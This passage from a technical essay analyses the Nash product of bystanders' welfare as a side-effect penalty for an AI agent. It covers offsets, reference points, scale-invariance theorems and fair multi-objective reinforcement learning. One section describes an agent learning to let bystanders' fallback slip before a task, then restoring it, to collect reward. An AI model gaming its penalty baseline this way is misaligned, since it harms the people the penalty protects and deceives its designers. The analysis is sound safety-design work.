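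Matt and colleagues prefer the *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule*, which uses a second reference level, the best that each person could hope for. It moves everyone the same fraction of the way from their fallback to their best, and makes that fraction as large as possible. They object that the Nash product can give a household a smaller allowance after a grid expansion that was meant to benefit it, which would discourage people from investing. In their simulation of a Swiss network with five households, maximizing the product of exports also led to rather unequal cuts, depending on each household's distance from the substation.

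A grid operator can get the second reference level from what a household's panels could produce. For bystanders, it is the number that Sprumont considers hard to determine, and there is no obvious limit to how much a capable AI could do for Ben. The Nash product needs only the fallback, which is an advantage here.

In our example, an entitlement of 3 for each person gives N a score of 49, B 10.5 and A 6. Plan D would score (−2.9) × (−2.9) = 8.41 and beat plan A if the designer didn't exclude it. With C and D excluded because both leave someone below 3, the remaining order is sensible. The log form then gives the strongest protection to people who are close to losing what they are entitled to, which is where a designer would most want it, and no other candidate disagreement point does this.

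The drawback is that someone has to decide what people are entitled to and translate it into values. Defining an entitlement as a state of affairs, such as having a working kitchen and enough food for the week, is safer than defining it as a number, because the value of that state then changes with each person's scale. An entitlement can also be impossible to honour. Matt and colleagues note that the grid may not be able to run even if every household makes the agreed equal cut. Cal, whose oven broke before the agent arrived, may be below his entitlement under every plan, so ruling out every plan that leaves someone below their entitlement would leave the agent with no plan. The designer needs another rule for people who are below the disagreement point through no fault of the agent, such as counting only the people whose entitlement the agent can still affect.

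### Moving the zero

If the designer sets the disagreement point from what people report, people have a reason to exaggerate. With both zeros at 0, the agent prefers plan B, and Ana can switch it to plan A by claiming a reference value slightly above 1.2. Ben can respond by raising his own. If he claims e, Ana has to claim more than 1.2 × (1 + e) to get plan A, which is 3.6 when e is 2. Once Ana claims more than 6 and Ben more than 4, each plan leaves someone below their claimed value, and the designer has to reject both.

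Forum contributors have analysed this problem for an AI with many users, where the disagreement point is everyone's death. A user can gain by claiming that a bearable outcome is worse than death, because that removes it from the list of possible agreements. If too many users do this, no agreement remains and everyone dies. This danger discourages lying, but some chance of disaster remains. Bystanders have no such reason to hold back, because if their claims rule out every plan, the AI does nothing and Ana and Ben keep their 10 points each.

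Fixing everyone's scale in advance would not remove the incentive to misreport. In *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities*, Aziz and Brown (2020) prove that people can sometimes gain by lying under Nash's bargaining rule, even when they can rate each item only 1 or 0. In their setting, each person receives one unit in total, which may consist of chances of getting several items.

People can also move the zero without saying anything about themselves. Under the worst-outcome rule, whoever lists the possible plans can add plan C to favour plan A, or plan D to favour plan B.

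The agent may be the most effective manipulator of the disagreement point. Nash studied negotiations in which each side first chooses a threat, because lowering the other side's fallback leads to a better deal. An AI agent could do the same without intending a threat if it learns that a lower zero brings more reward. This could happen if the designer resets the disagreement point to the current state at the start of each task. A robot that lets Ana and Ben slip to 9 and 4 before its second task, and then restores both to 10, scores 1 × 6 = 6 for that task. A robot that never caused the damage scores 0 × 0 = 0.

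Fixing the point once, before the robot first acts, would remove this incentive. But if the point were fixed on Monday and still used on Friday, the penalty would reflect changes the robot didn't cause, such as the dessert melting and the plumber's visit. Updating the point with a forecast of what would have happened without the robot avoids both problems, as long as the forecast starts from the world as it was on Monday and comes from a model the robot can't influence.

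## Adding a constant to avoid zeros

A common way to stop one ruined bystander from wiping out the whole product is to add a constant e, the *offset*, to every value before multiplying or taking logarithms:

F = (V₁ + e) × (V₂ + e) × … × (Vₙ + e)

F = log(V₁ + e) + log(V₂ + e) + … + log(Vₙ + e)

The doughnut server described earlier adds 1 to each customer's count, and the orchard experiment adds 5 to each agent's harvest. *On Fair and Efficient Allocations of Indivisible Public Goods* (2021) reports that researchers studying how to pick public projects within a budget also added 1 to each person's utility.

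Adding an offset e to everyone's V is the same as setting everyone's disagreement point to −e, because V + e = V − (−e). This puts the zero of each person's factor below the point of ruin, so a ruined person contributes a factor of e instead of 0. Cal, with his broken oven, contributes e under every plan and no longer affects the ranking. Without his factor, Plan C, which leaves Ana with 30 and Ben with 0, scores (30 + e) × e and beats ruining them both, which scores e².

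### From the product to the sum

For two people, the offset product expands to

(V_Ana + e)(V_Ben + e) = e² + e · (V_Ana + V_Ben) + V_Ana · V_Ben

The e² is the same for every plan, so only the other two terms affect the ranking. The ranking depends on the product when e is very small, with the sum only breaking near-ties, and on the sum when e is very large.

Without the e² term, doing nothing scores 100 + 20e, plan A scores 36 + 13e, plan B scores 39 + 12.5e, plan C scores 30e and plan D scores 0.01 + 0.2e. Each score is a straight line in e whose intercept is the plan's product and whose slope is the plan's sum. The ranking changes wherever two lines cross. C overtakes A when 30e = 36 + 13e, at e = 36/17, or about 2.12. A overtakes B when 0.5e = 3, at e = 6.

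| Offset e | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0003 | N, B, A, D, C |
| 0.0004 to 2.12 | N, B, A, C, D |
| 2.12 to 2.23 | N, B, C, A, D |
| 2.23 to 6 | N, C, B, A, D |
| 6 to 10 | N, C, A, B, D |
| above 10 | C, N, A, B, D |

The last row is the ranking by sum. The second row may be the most sensible of the six, because it puts plan C below the other plans that leave anyone with a decent life but above plan D, which ruins both people. A tiny offset is enough to correct that oddity of the plain product.

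With the offset, the penalty also no longer rules out ruining someone, as the log form does. Taking everything from Ben scores better than doing nothing if Ana's value rises above 20 + 100/e, which is 1,020 when e is 0.1, 120 when e is 1 and 30 when e is 10. In larger groups, much smaller gains per person are enough. If 100 people each have 10 and e is 1, ruining one of them raises the product once the other 99 each gain about 2.7%, whereas the sum rises once they each gain about 1%.

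### Units matter again

At e = 3, plan C scores 33 × 3 = 99 and plan A scores 12 × 7 = 84, so the rule ranks plan C higher even though it ruins Ben. Doubling Ben's numbers changes nothing about his life, but it reverses the ranking. Plan A now leaves him with 8 and scores 12 × 11 = 132, while plan C still leaves him with 0 and scores 99.

Multiplying Ben's numbers by k has the same effect on the ranking as dividing his offset by k. For example, doubling his numbers has the same effect as halving his offset, because 2V + 3 = 2 × (V + 1.5). With e = 3, the agent switches from C to A once Ben's numbers grow by about 31%.

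An offset makes the ranking depend even on a unit that everybody shares, because an offset of 3 is a different amount in a different unit. The sum, the minimum and the plain product all give the same ranking when we double both Ana's and Ben's numbers. With e = 3, doubling both gives plan A 21 × 11 = 231 and plan C 63 × 3 = 189, so A again overtakes C.

Economists have met the same problem in data analysis. Suppose they want to estimate the percentage by which job training raises working hours. Differences in logarithms approximate percentage changes, but some people work zero hours and log(0) is undefined, so many researchers use log(1 + Y) instead, where Y is the number of hours. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) shows that if the training changes how many people work zero hours, a researcher can make the estimate as large or as small as they like by choosing the unit of Y.

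For example, suppose one person goes from 0 to 10 hours of work a week and another goes from 20 to 22. If we use the natural logarithm of 1 + Y, where Y is hours worked, the first change counts as 2.40 and the second as 0.09. If we measure hours per year instead, the first counts as 6.26 and the second as 0.10. Changing the unit greatly increases the value given to starting work but hardly affects the value given to working more. Chen and Roth find that multiplying Y by a factor a shifts the average effect by roughly log a times the change in the share of people above zero.

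The problem is common in published work. Chen and Roth replicated papers in the *American Economic Review* that used a similar transformation, the inverse hyperbolic sine. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100, as in converting dollars to cents, changed the estimate by more than 100%. Results with log(1 + Y) were similar.

In a side-effect penalty, the zeros represent people who are ruined. At e = 1, the log form scores plan C 1.36 points below doing nothing. If we multiply everyone's numbers by 100 and keep e = 1, that gap grows to 5.81. Plan A leaves nobody at zero, and the gap between it and doing nothing grows only from 0.88 to 1.02. The choice of unit therefore has a large effect on the penalty for ruin and little effect on the penalty for lesser harms.

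Chen and Roth also prove that when outcomes can be zero, no measure of the effect can at once be an average of effects on individuals, be independent of units and be calculable from experimental data. This result doesn't carry over to the penalty, because the agent's model supplies each bystander's value under every plan, whereas an experiment never shows the same person both with and without training. They recommend that researchers who care more about gains to the poor should state directly how much a move from zero to one is worth, in terms of percentage changes elsewhere. A designer can similarly decide how heavily to penalize ruin and work out the offset from that.

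### Offsets in proportion to a person's range

Scale invariance returns if each person's offset is a fixed fraction of some quantity measured in that person's own units, such as the range between their worst and best outcomes. Across the five courses of action, Ana's range is 29.9 and Ben's is 10, so an offset of 10% of the range is 2.99 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Plan A then scores 11.99 × 5 = 59.95 and plan C scores 32.99 × 1 = 32.99. Doubling Ben's numbers also doubles his offset, so the order stays the same.

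Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, use this kind of normalization for decisions such as which public projects a city should fund. They rescale each voter's utilities so that the voter's favourite item is worth 1, then maximize the sum of log(ℓ + utility), where ℓ is the offset. In the original units, each voter's offset is ℓ times the value of their favourite item.

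Fain and colleagues want outcomes that are fair to groups as well as individuals. If half the voters agree on what they want, each of them should get about half of the most they could get. Fain and colleagues prove that when a city picks one option on each of several issues, an offset of 1 comes close to this ideal for every group at once. In any group, at least one member falls short of their share by at most 2 units, where a unit is the value of that member's favourite item.

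For example, suppose there are ten issues, each with two options. Ten voters each get 1 point from the first option on one issue, a different issue for each voter, and nothing from any other outcome. Another ten voters get 1 point from the second option on every issue and 0.1 from the first. Maximizing the plain product means choosing the first option every time, because any other choice leaves someone with zero. All 20 voters then get 1 point. With an offset of 1, choosing the second option every time gives the largest product, about 26 billion, compared with about 1 million for choosing the first every time. The second group then gets 10 points each, and the first group gets nothing.

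Fain and colleagues argue that this result is fairer, since the second group is half the population and agrees on everything. That is reasonable for voters, who lose one vote on one issue, but worrying for a side-effect penalty, where the same arithmetic would leave ten people ruined so that ten others could flourish.

Normalizing doesn't determine how large the offset should be. For decisions where choosing one item can rule out others, their guarantee uses an offset of at least 5. When the projects must fit within a budget, they show that no fixed offset can guarantee a good result and use another method instead.

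The range also depends on the list of possible plans. Suppose the designer uses each person's full range as the offset. With all five courses of action on the list, plan B beats plan A by 592 to 545. If plan C is no longer possible, Ana's and Ben's values both run from 0.1 to 10, so both offsets become 9.9 and plan A beats plan B by 262.7 to 260.8. The same reversal happened when each person's worst outcome served as the disagreement point.

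A fraction r of the person's starting value is probably a better choice, because it doesn't depend on the list of plans. In the log form, the penalty for ruining somebody is then log(1 + 1/r), regardless of their units or how much they had. With r at 1%, that is about 4.6 points before multiplying by the caring coefficient. The designer would have to leave out anyone who starts at zero, such as Cal, because their offset would also be zero. This rule also treats ruining a person with little to look forward to as equal to ruining somebody with a great deal, which is an interpersonal comparison.

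### Learning policies for the Nash objective

A learning agent needs a finite objective throughout training. Zimeng Fan and three co-authors worked on this problem in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent serves several users, each with a separate reward, and tries to maximize the expected geometric mean of the users' total rewards.

They prove that even getting within a certain fixed factor of the best policy is *NP-hard*, so computer scientists don't expect a fast general method to exist. The proof uses a setting where items arrive one at a time and the agent chooses who gets each one. A near-optimal policy would produce a near-optimal division of goods that can't be split, which earlier work had shown is hard to find. By contrast, there is an efficient method for maximizing the geometric mean of the users' *expected* totals, the objective that favoured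 the coin flip described earlier.

The agent also needs memory. Suppose chance gives one of ten users a point, and the agent then has to choose nine users who get a point each. An agent that remembers who got the first point can leave that user out, so everyone ends with 1 and the geometric mean is 1. An agent that looks only at the current state guesses right one time in ten and otherwise leaves someone with nothing, which gives a score of 0, so its expected score is 0.1.

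The considerate agent avoids this difficulty because F depends only on the final state. This works only if the state records everything that matters to the bystanders, and recording all of that can make the number of states grow very quickly.

Welfare Q-Learning, the algorithm in the 2022 paper, changes ordinary Q-learning in two ways. For each state and action, it stores a separate expected future reward for each user instead of a single number. When it picks an action, it adds these expected rewards to what each user has already received and chooses the action with the highest welfare, so users who have received little so far get priority.

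Fan et al. give a proof that the stored estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal. The proof appears to have a gap. It requires that a small change in the estimates cause only a small change in the next update. But if one action is predicted to give two users (4, 1) and another (1, 4), a tiny change in the estimates can switch the choice from the first to the second, which changes each user's forecast by 3 points. The experiments are better evidence that the method works in practice.

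In the first experiment, a simulated taxi serves passengers on several routes, and each route counts as a user. A delivery earns 30 points for its route, and an invalid pick-up or drop-off takes 10 points from every route. Fan's group averaged results over 50 runs, with 10,000 steps per episode. Welfare Q-Learning had the highest average Nash welfare and the second-highest total reward. Optimizing the best weighted sum of rewards gave the highest total reward but the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi concentrated on the easiest routes. A policy that switched routes every 227 steps, the best interval found by a search, did almost as well as Welfare Q-Learning. Learning took longer with more routes.

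The second experiment tested scale invariance. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid collects gold, gems and swords, worth 10 points each. An agent trained on the weighted sum mostly neglected swords. When the researchers raised the value of a sword to 50, the weighted-sum agent collected swords and ignored gems. The Nash agent collected a similar mixture at both sword values.

However, the program maximized the sum of ln(R + λ), not the geometric mean itself. Here R is a user's total and λ is a positive constant that keeps the logarithm defined when R = 0. The paper gives no value for λ. With thousands of points at stake, λ would hardly matter at the end of an episode, so the test with swords is weak evidence about users close to zero. For a user with no deliveries, the first one adds 3.4 to the log term if λ is 1 and 12.6 if λ is 0.0001.

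Totals can also be negative. A route with no deliveries and one invalid drop-off has a total of −10, so the logarithm of the total plus λ is defined only if λ is above 10. Fan's group avoids this problem by considering only policies whose totals are never negative. A designer who wants to protect bystanders can't do the same, because the penalty has to rank harmful policies, and their totals can be negative.

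### Newer methods

Later work in the same line of research gives better guarantees. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2023, revised 2025) include the time and each user's accumulated reward in the state used for planning. Their method finds an approximately optimal policy in *pseudopolynomial* time, meaning the running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem as well as the length of its description.

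Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026) note in *AETDICE* that methods of this type rely on smoothness conditions. The logarithm fails such conditions at zero, where its slope is infinite. Adding an offset e keeps the score finite and limits the slope to 1/e, which can help secure a guarantee.

Other recent work avoids the offset. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) defines its welfare functions only for strictly positive values. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) measures regret with the plain product, which needs no logarithm.

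*FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the logarithm with no offset and trains an agent from a fixed set of recorded experience. In one test, the agent walks through four rooms with three goals, each rewarding a different party. The data were 300 runs by an agent that moved at random. A policy trained to maximize the sum of returns headed for the nearest goal, for a total of 0.086. The Nash policy spread its visits almost evenly across the goals, for a total of 0.082. Its sum of logs was −10.77, compared with −17.33 for the sum-maximizing policy and −16.10 for the random agent.

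If we add the popular offset of 1 to each of these returns before taking logarithms, the policy that maximizes the sum scores at least 0.0825, however its total return of 0.086 is divided among the three parties. The Nash policy scores at most 0.0809. The returns are so small next to 1 that the offset product behaves like a sum, so it favors the uneven policy that maximizes the sum.

*AETDICE* extends the method to objectives that apply a logarithm or another curve to the result of each run before averaging. In one experiment, a simulated two-legged robot trained for energy efficiency kept falling over, so Kim and colleagues added the term log(safety score − threshold), with the threshold at 80% of the highest possible score. The robot then stayed upright. Subtracting a threshold moves the zero up, which is the opposite of what adding an offset does. A minimum entitlement also moves the zero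 up, and both have the same difficulty with a bystander like Cal.

### Testing an offset

A designer who uses an offset should check whether the agent's choices depend on it. The first test is to vary e over several powers of ten and record where the ranking changes. In our example, the ranking at e = 1 holds for e from about 0.0004 to 2.12. Since multiplying everyone's numbers by k is equivalent to dividing e by k, varying e also tests any change of unit that applies to everyone.

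The second test rescales one person's numbers at a time. The table keeps e at 1 and changes only Ben's unit.

| Ben's numbers multiplied by | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 100 | N, B, A, C, D |
| 1 | N, B, A, C, D |
| 0.5 | N, C, A, B, D |
| 0.1 | C, N, A, B, D |

The ranking stays the same if Ben's numbers are multiplied by a hundred, but it changes if they are halved. If his values had been recorded in units ten times as large, the agent would prefer ruining him to doing nothing. The first test doesn't show how close this reversal is, because it changes both offsets together. The designer has to repeat the second test for every bystander whose unit is uncertain.

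Since the agent also weighs F against its task reward, the tests should cover the size of the penalty. In the log form with e = 1, a caring coefficient of about 7.3 is enough to stop the agent from choosing plan C for 10 points of task reward. If everyone's numbers are 100 times as large, a coefficient of 1.7 is enough. If a designer tuned the coefficient on the larger numbers and then switched to the smaller ones, the agent would ruin Ben for 10 points.

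If a plausible change of unit reverses a choice, adjusting e until the results look right only fits it to the cases the designer tested. Setting each person's offset to a fraction r of their starting value removes the dependence on units. The designer can then vary r, which directly sets how heavily the product penalizes ruin.

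## Whether scale invariance justifies the Nash product

An offset makes the ranking depend on people's units again, which is a defect only if a good ranking must not depend on them. The usual argument for this requirement is as follows. Nobody can tell whether a point of Ana's welfare is worth as much as a point of Ben's, so the unit chosen for each is arbitrary. An arbitrary choice shouldn't decide who gets hurt, so the ranking must stay the same when either unit changes. Only the Nash product has this property, so the agent should use it.

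Mathematicians have proved several versions of the claim that only the product qualifies, but each needs assumptions that the short argument leaves out. Economists and philosophers also dispute whether welfare can be compared between people, and whether scale invariance would follow if it couldn't.

### Nash's axioms

The original version comes from Nash's 1950 paper on bargaining. Two people can agree on any of a set of bargains, including random mixtures of them, and each has a fallback if they fail to agree. Nash placed four conditions on the bargain they reach:

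- No other available bargain is better for one of them and worse for neither.
- If the set of bargains looks the same from both sides, they gain equally.
- Changing the unit or the zero of either person's values doesn't change the bargain.
- Removing bargains they would not have chosen doesn't change the bargain. Economists call this condition *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

He proved that his bargaining rule, which maximizes the product of the gains, is the only one that satisfies all four.

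For example, suppose the fallback is zero for both Ana and Ben. They can have 10 each, or 1 for Ana and 100 for Ben, or a coin toss between the two with any odds. Each outcome has a product of 100, but a fair coin gives expected values of 5.5 and 55, whose product of 302.5 is the highest they can reach. If we divide Ana's numbers by 5.5 and Ben's by 55, the fair coin becomes (1, 1) and the two outcomes become about (1.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 1.82). Every available bargain now lies on or below the line where the two values add up to 2.

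If every point on or below that line were available, the set would be symmetric, so Ana and Ben would have to gain equally. The best equal gain is (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points doesn't change that choice, and neither does changing the units back, so they choose the fair coin.

This reasoning applies better to bargainers than to bystanders, because Ana can't refuse the fair coin, which gives her an even chance of dropping from 10 to 1. Nash's theorem also identifies only the best bargain, while a penalty has to rank all the outcomes.

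### Weighted products and dictators

The earlier derivation of the product ranked all outcomes, but it assumed that the rule treats Ana and Ben alike. *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Weymark and Tsui, 1997) drops that assumption. It studies scale-invariant rankings that are also *continuous*, which means that tiny changes in people's values never make the ranking jump. The rankings must also satisfy one of two conditions. *Weak Pareto* requires an outcome to rank higher if it is better for everybody. *Strong Pareto* also requires an outcome to rank higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

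| Values allowed | With weak Pareto | With strong Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | a weighted product | a weighted product in which everyone counts |
| Positive or zero | a weighted product | no ranking qualifies |
| Any sign | one person's values decide everything | no ranking qualifies |

A weighted product raises each person's value to a power before multiplying, as in V_Ana^a × V_Ben^b. Weak Pareto allows some of the powers to be zero, so a rule that gives Ben's value no weight passes the test even when all values are positive.

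Scale invariance does not determine the power to which each person's value is raised. The equal powers of the Nash product need a further axiom, *anonymity*, which requires the ranking to stay the same when people trade places. Without it, the powers can differ, and a small difference can change the agent's choice. Plan B beats plan A by 39 to 36 when the powers are equal, but raising Ana's value to the power of 1.2 puts plan A ahead, by 55.9 to 55.8.

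Anonymity also reintroduces a comparison between people. Together with scale invariance, it implies that doubling Ana's value exactly offsets halving Ben's. That judgement may be reasonable, but a designer who claims to know nothing about how Ana's welfare compares with Ben's has no basis for it.

Plan C, which leaves Ana with 30 and Ben with zero, raised the case with zeros. If Ana has 30 and Ben's value shrinks towards zero, the product eventually falls below that of any outcome that leaves both of them with the same small positive amount. By continuity, plan C can't rank above any such outcome, however small the amount, so it can't rank above ruining them both. But strong Pareto requires it to, because Ana is better off under plan C and Ben is no worse off.

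### A proof on a graph

*Strong dictatorship via ratio-scale measurable utilities* (Nebel 2023) gives a shorter proof of the result for values of any sign. For two people, the proof fits on a graph with Ana's value on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical axis. The axes cross at the origin, where both values are zero, and divide the graph into four quadrants. Rescaling Ana's and Ben's values can move a point anywhere within its quadrant but never out of it, because multiplying a value by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The origin stays where it is.

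If one point in a quadrant is better than the origin, rescaling shows that every point in that quadrant is. The points in a quadrant can't all tie with the origin, because they would then tie with each other, and some are better for both people than others. Each quadrant is therefore either entirely better or entirely worse than the origin. The quadrant where both values are positive is better, and the one where both are negative is worse. That leaves the two mixed quadrants, where one person's value is positive and the other's is negative.

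Suppose both mixed quadrants were worse than the origin. Then (0, −1) would be too, because it is worse for both people than (0.1, −0.9), which lies in a mixed quadrant. The same is true of every point where one person is at zero and the other is below it. By continuity, (0, −1) would also be worse than any point close enough to the origin, including (−d, 0) for some small d. Since (−d, 0) would be worse than the origin, by continuity again it would be worse than (0, −e) for some small e.

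Multiplying Ben's values by e turns (0, −1) into (0, −e) and leaves (−d, 0) unchanged. Since (0, −1) is worse than (−d, 0), the point (0, −e) must be worse than (−d, 0) too. But we have just found the opposite, so the mixed quadrants can't both be worse than the origin. A parallel argument shows that they can't both be better.

One mixed quadrant is therefore better than the origin and the other is worse. If the better quadrant is the one where Ana is above zero, any outcome that leaves her above zero is better than the origin, whatever happens to Ben.

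The last step extends this to all other comparisons, showing that Ana's value alone decides every one. Weak Pareto and continuity ensure that (2, 0) is at least as good as (1, 0). If the two tied, halving Ana's values would make (1, 0) tie with (0.5, 0), and so on down to the origin. Then (2, 0) would tie with the origin, which is false, so (2, 0) is better than (1, 0). Ben's value can't reverse this. If (2, −50) were no better than (1, 0), that would remain true as we multiplied Ben's values by smaller and smaller fractions, so (2, 0) would be no better than (1, 0) either.

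This matters to a designer who measures harm as a change from doing nothing, because such changes can be negative. If Ana is the dictator, the ranking is C, N, A, B, D, and the agent prefers ruining Ben to leaving everyone alone. If Ben is the dictator, the ranking is N, B, A, D, C. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain product of the changes, but only because the product violates weak Pareto by ranking plan D above plan B, though both people are better off under B.

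Giving up continuity would not be enough to let a scale-invariant rule treat people equally. If the rule treats Ana and Ben alike, then (1, −1) ties with (−1, 1). By scale invariance, we can double Ben's numbers, so (1, −2) ties with (−1, 2). By equal treatment, Ana and Ben can trade places, so (1, −2) also ties with (−2, 1). Then (−1, 2) ties with (−2, 1), even though the first is better for both people.

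Nebel suggests that the theorem may be the best case that a defensible continuous ranking needs comparisons between people, though he adds that the argument has considerable subtleties. If ruling out comparisons leads to dictatorship as soon as losses are possible, the designer has a reason to look for a way of comparing people.

### A zero for every person

Some philosophers believe that welfare has a natural zero but no unit that people share (Nebel cites Skyrms and Narens 2019). If they are right, the theorem for positive values applies directly to people above zero. However, the values a machine learns often have no meaningful zero, so the designer has to supply one.

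Because of scale invariance, a designer who multiplies people's values doesn't need to know how their units compare, as they would if they added the values. But they do need to know everyone's zero, which doesn't matter for addition. Either the units or the zeros can decide the ranking, as the example of plans A and B showed.

Endriss shows that the same four requirements single out the Nash ranking when combined with scale invariance, and the sum when combined with independence of everyone's zero. Not knowing people's units is therefore no stronger a reason to use the product than not knowing their zeros is to use the sum. Someone who knows neither the units nor the zeros can't use either argument.

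The case for the Nash product is stronger when zero is easy to identify but a unit isn't. Income is an example, if zero means destitution and nobody knows how much a given amount of money is worth to each person. The probability that someone can still do their task has an equally clear zero, but it also has a clear maximum, so the designer could reasonably use the probabilities as they are and would have less need for scale invariance.

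### A new unit or a new life

Suppose Ben's numbers double under every plan. Someone may have started measuring his welfare in a smaller unit, or his life may really have become twice as good. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat these cases the same, so if it ignores changes of unit, it also ignores real changes of the same size.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that this is a flaw in the standard theory. They credit Amartya Sen with drawing attention to the distinction in 1977. In their example, two people measure their welfare in the same unit and society has to choose between x and y.

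| Situation | Outcome x | Outcome y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (40, 70) | (50, 50) |
| Everyone's welfare falls by half | (20, 35) | (25, 25) |
| Welfare stays at that level, but the unit is half as large | (40, 70) | (50, 50) |

Society first chooses x, because x has the larger total. After the fall in welfare, society chooses y, because its policy is to put the worst-off person first whenever anyone drops below a fixed minimum. Halving the unit doesn't change anyone's life, so society should still choose y. But the numbers are now the same as at the start, so a rule that depends only on the numbers must choose x. The standard theory therefore rules out the policy, though nothing seems wrong with it.

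Morreau and Weymark's remedy is to give the rule the units along with the numbers. Sakamoto's *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality* (2021) illustrates this with incomes, assuming that a dollar is worth 100 yen. A rule that gives extra weight to low incomes in dollars can rank incomes in yen the same way if it first multiplies them by 0.01. Without the currency labels, the rule would rank incomes of 100 and 500 yen above incomes of 1 and 5 dollars, even though they have the same purchasing power.

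If a rule takes account of units, requiring that a change of unit make no difference excludes very little. Offsets set as a fraction of each person's starting value meet this requirement, and so does the sum. For example, if one of Ben's points counts for half as much as one of Ana's and someone doubles Ben's numbers, the sum can count each of his new points for a quarter as much as one of Ana's. Nebel, whose proof relies on scale invariance, notes that in other papers he has questioned whether unmeasurable units justify an invariance requirement.

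This is a strong objection to deriving the product from scale invariance, but it doesn't tell the designer how many of Ben's points are worth one of Ana's. If nobody can answer that question, labelling the units won't help. Scale invariance is also still a useful safeguard when nobody has recorded the units of learned values, because it prevents an arbitrary choice of units from deciding who bears the harm. That is a good engineering reason to use the product, though not a moral one.

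### Trivial and vital interests

A rule that ignores the units of people's utilities also ignores how much each person has at stake. Suppose the agent's model of Ana covers only her video streaming, its model of Ben covers only the dialysis machine that keeps him alive, and both utilities start at 10. A plan that halves Ana's utility has a Nash product of 5 × 10 = 50. A plan that halves Ben's utility and raises Ana's to 10.1 has a product of 10.1 × 5 = 50.5, so the agent prefers the plan that endangers Ben.

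Multiplying Ben's numbers by a constant can't give his interest more weight under the product. Squaring them can, and it gives scores of 500 and 252.5. But the designer then has to decide how much more the dialysis matters than the streaming, a decision that scale invariance was supposed to make unnecessary.

The objection is weaker when each value covers everything a person can expect from the future. Losing half of that is grave for anyone, so counting Ana's loss and Ben's equally is easier to defend. But the values in the published experiments with considerate agents are narrow, such as a forecast of how well someone's cooking will go. When values are this narrow, losing the same proportion can harm one person much more than another.

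### A common unit

The argument from units begins with the claim that nobody can compare Ana's welfare with Ben's. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, August 2026) defines conditions under which such comparisons make sense. It starts with a case where an extra dollar adds one point to each person's value, whatever else that person has. A difference of five points then means the same for everyone, namely the value of five dollars.

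Caradonna and Raines replace the dollar with any family of changes to the world whose sizes add, so that a change of size 2 followed by one of size 3 has the same result as a change of size 5. If a change of size t always raises everybody's value by exactly t, the values share a unit, and they call the values *interpersonally comparable*. They claim that a planner who treats the numbers as measurements on one scale is being consistent, not that people with the same numbers feel the same.

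Ana and Ben have no common unit if they want exactly opposite things, because no change can raise both their values. Two people with identical preferences can also lack one, for example if one person's values are the logarithms of the other's. In the dollar case, doubling Ben's numbers but not Ana's would break the common unit, since a dollar would then add two points for him and one for her. The argument from units relies on that rescaling being harmless.

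Caradonna and Raines prove that a planner must add up values that share a unit, given strong Pareto, anonymity and two conditions on the information the planner uses. This doesn't rule out the Nash product, because they also show that it is a sum of comparable values in one particular unit.

For example, suppose people face lotteries over money prizes and all prefer more money to less. One possible unit of value is the gain from moving one percentage point of probability from the worst prize to the best. This raises each person's value by 1% of the difference between their values for the two prizes, so adding up values in this unit gives relative utilitarianism. Another possible unit is the gain from raising the probability of every prize except the worst by 1% of its current level, and lowering the probability of the worst prize to match. This raises each person's value, measured from the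 worst prize, by 1%, so values in this unit are logarithms, and their sum is the log form of the Nash product.

Caradonna and Raines prove that if people's preferences are varied enough, every other common unit for such lotteries is a shift of probability like the first, a proportional change like the second, or a mixture of the two. Some mixtures lead to adding a constant, which can differ between people, to each person's value before taking the logarithm. These constants are the offsets of the previous section, so a designer who chooses them is in effect choosing a unit between those of the sum and the product.

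The choice of unit can change which policy is favoured. In an example from Caradonna and Raines, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and the richest spends most of its money on the first of two goods. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good. Adding up the households' welfare, measured in money at fixed reference prices, favours taxing the second good. Caradonna and Raines show that the logarithms of these money measures have a common unit, although the measures themselves do not. Adding the logarithms favours taxing the first good, so that the richest household pays more.

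The theory weakens the claim that comparison is impossible, but only for people whose preferences allow a common unit. The unit behind the Nash product exists only if one outcome is worse for everybody than any other possible outcome. For Ana and Ben, the designer would again have to add a shared catastrophe such as death. The theory also doesn't favour the product over the sum. Caradonna and Raines say that when several common units exist, one has to be chosen on economic or moral grounds. The product therefore can't be defended as a way to avoid comparing people, because it compares them by proportional changes.

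### Axioms for reinforcement learning

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, derive the Nash product for an agent whose policy affects several people with different rewards. They require a fair objective to satisfy strong Pareto, anonymity, a version of continuity that mixes policies, and an axiom about ratios. Under the ratio axiom, if one policy gives Ana 1.5 times and Ben 0.6 times what another policy gives them, and two policies in a different problem have the same ratios, the rule must rank both pairs the same way. They prove that when every state offers at least four actions, only the Nash product and rules that always rank policies in the same order as it does satisfy all four axioms. The minimum fails strong Pareto and the ratio axiom, and the generalized Gini rule fails the ratio axiom.

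The ratio axiom already implies scale invariance, since rescaling a person's values leaves their ratios unchanged. It also assumes that everyone has a meaningful zero. Mandal and Gan supply one by limiting rewards to between 0 and 1, which excludes the garden, where each step loses a point. Their result also requires everyone's value to be above zero, because the product violates strong Pareto when anyone's value is zero, as Weymark and Tsui's result implies it must.

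Mandal and Gan give a more direct reason to use the product. They prove that the policy with the highest product gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that is best for the worst-off person. In the coin example, the policy that is best for the worst-off person leaves Ana and Ben with 10 each, so the policy with the highest product must give Ana an expected amount of at least 5. The fair coin gives her 5.5. But the guarantee depends on being able to mix policies. If the agent can't toss a coin and the alternative gives Ben 101 instead of 100, the alternative has the higher product, and Ana gets 1. With 100 people, the guarantee is only 1% of what each would get under the policy that is best for the worst-off person.

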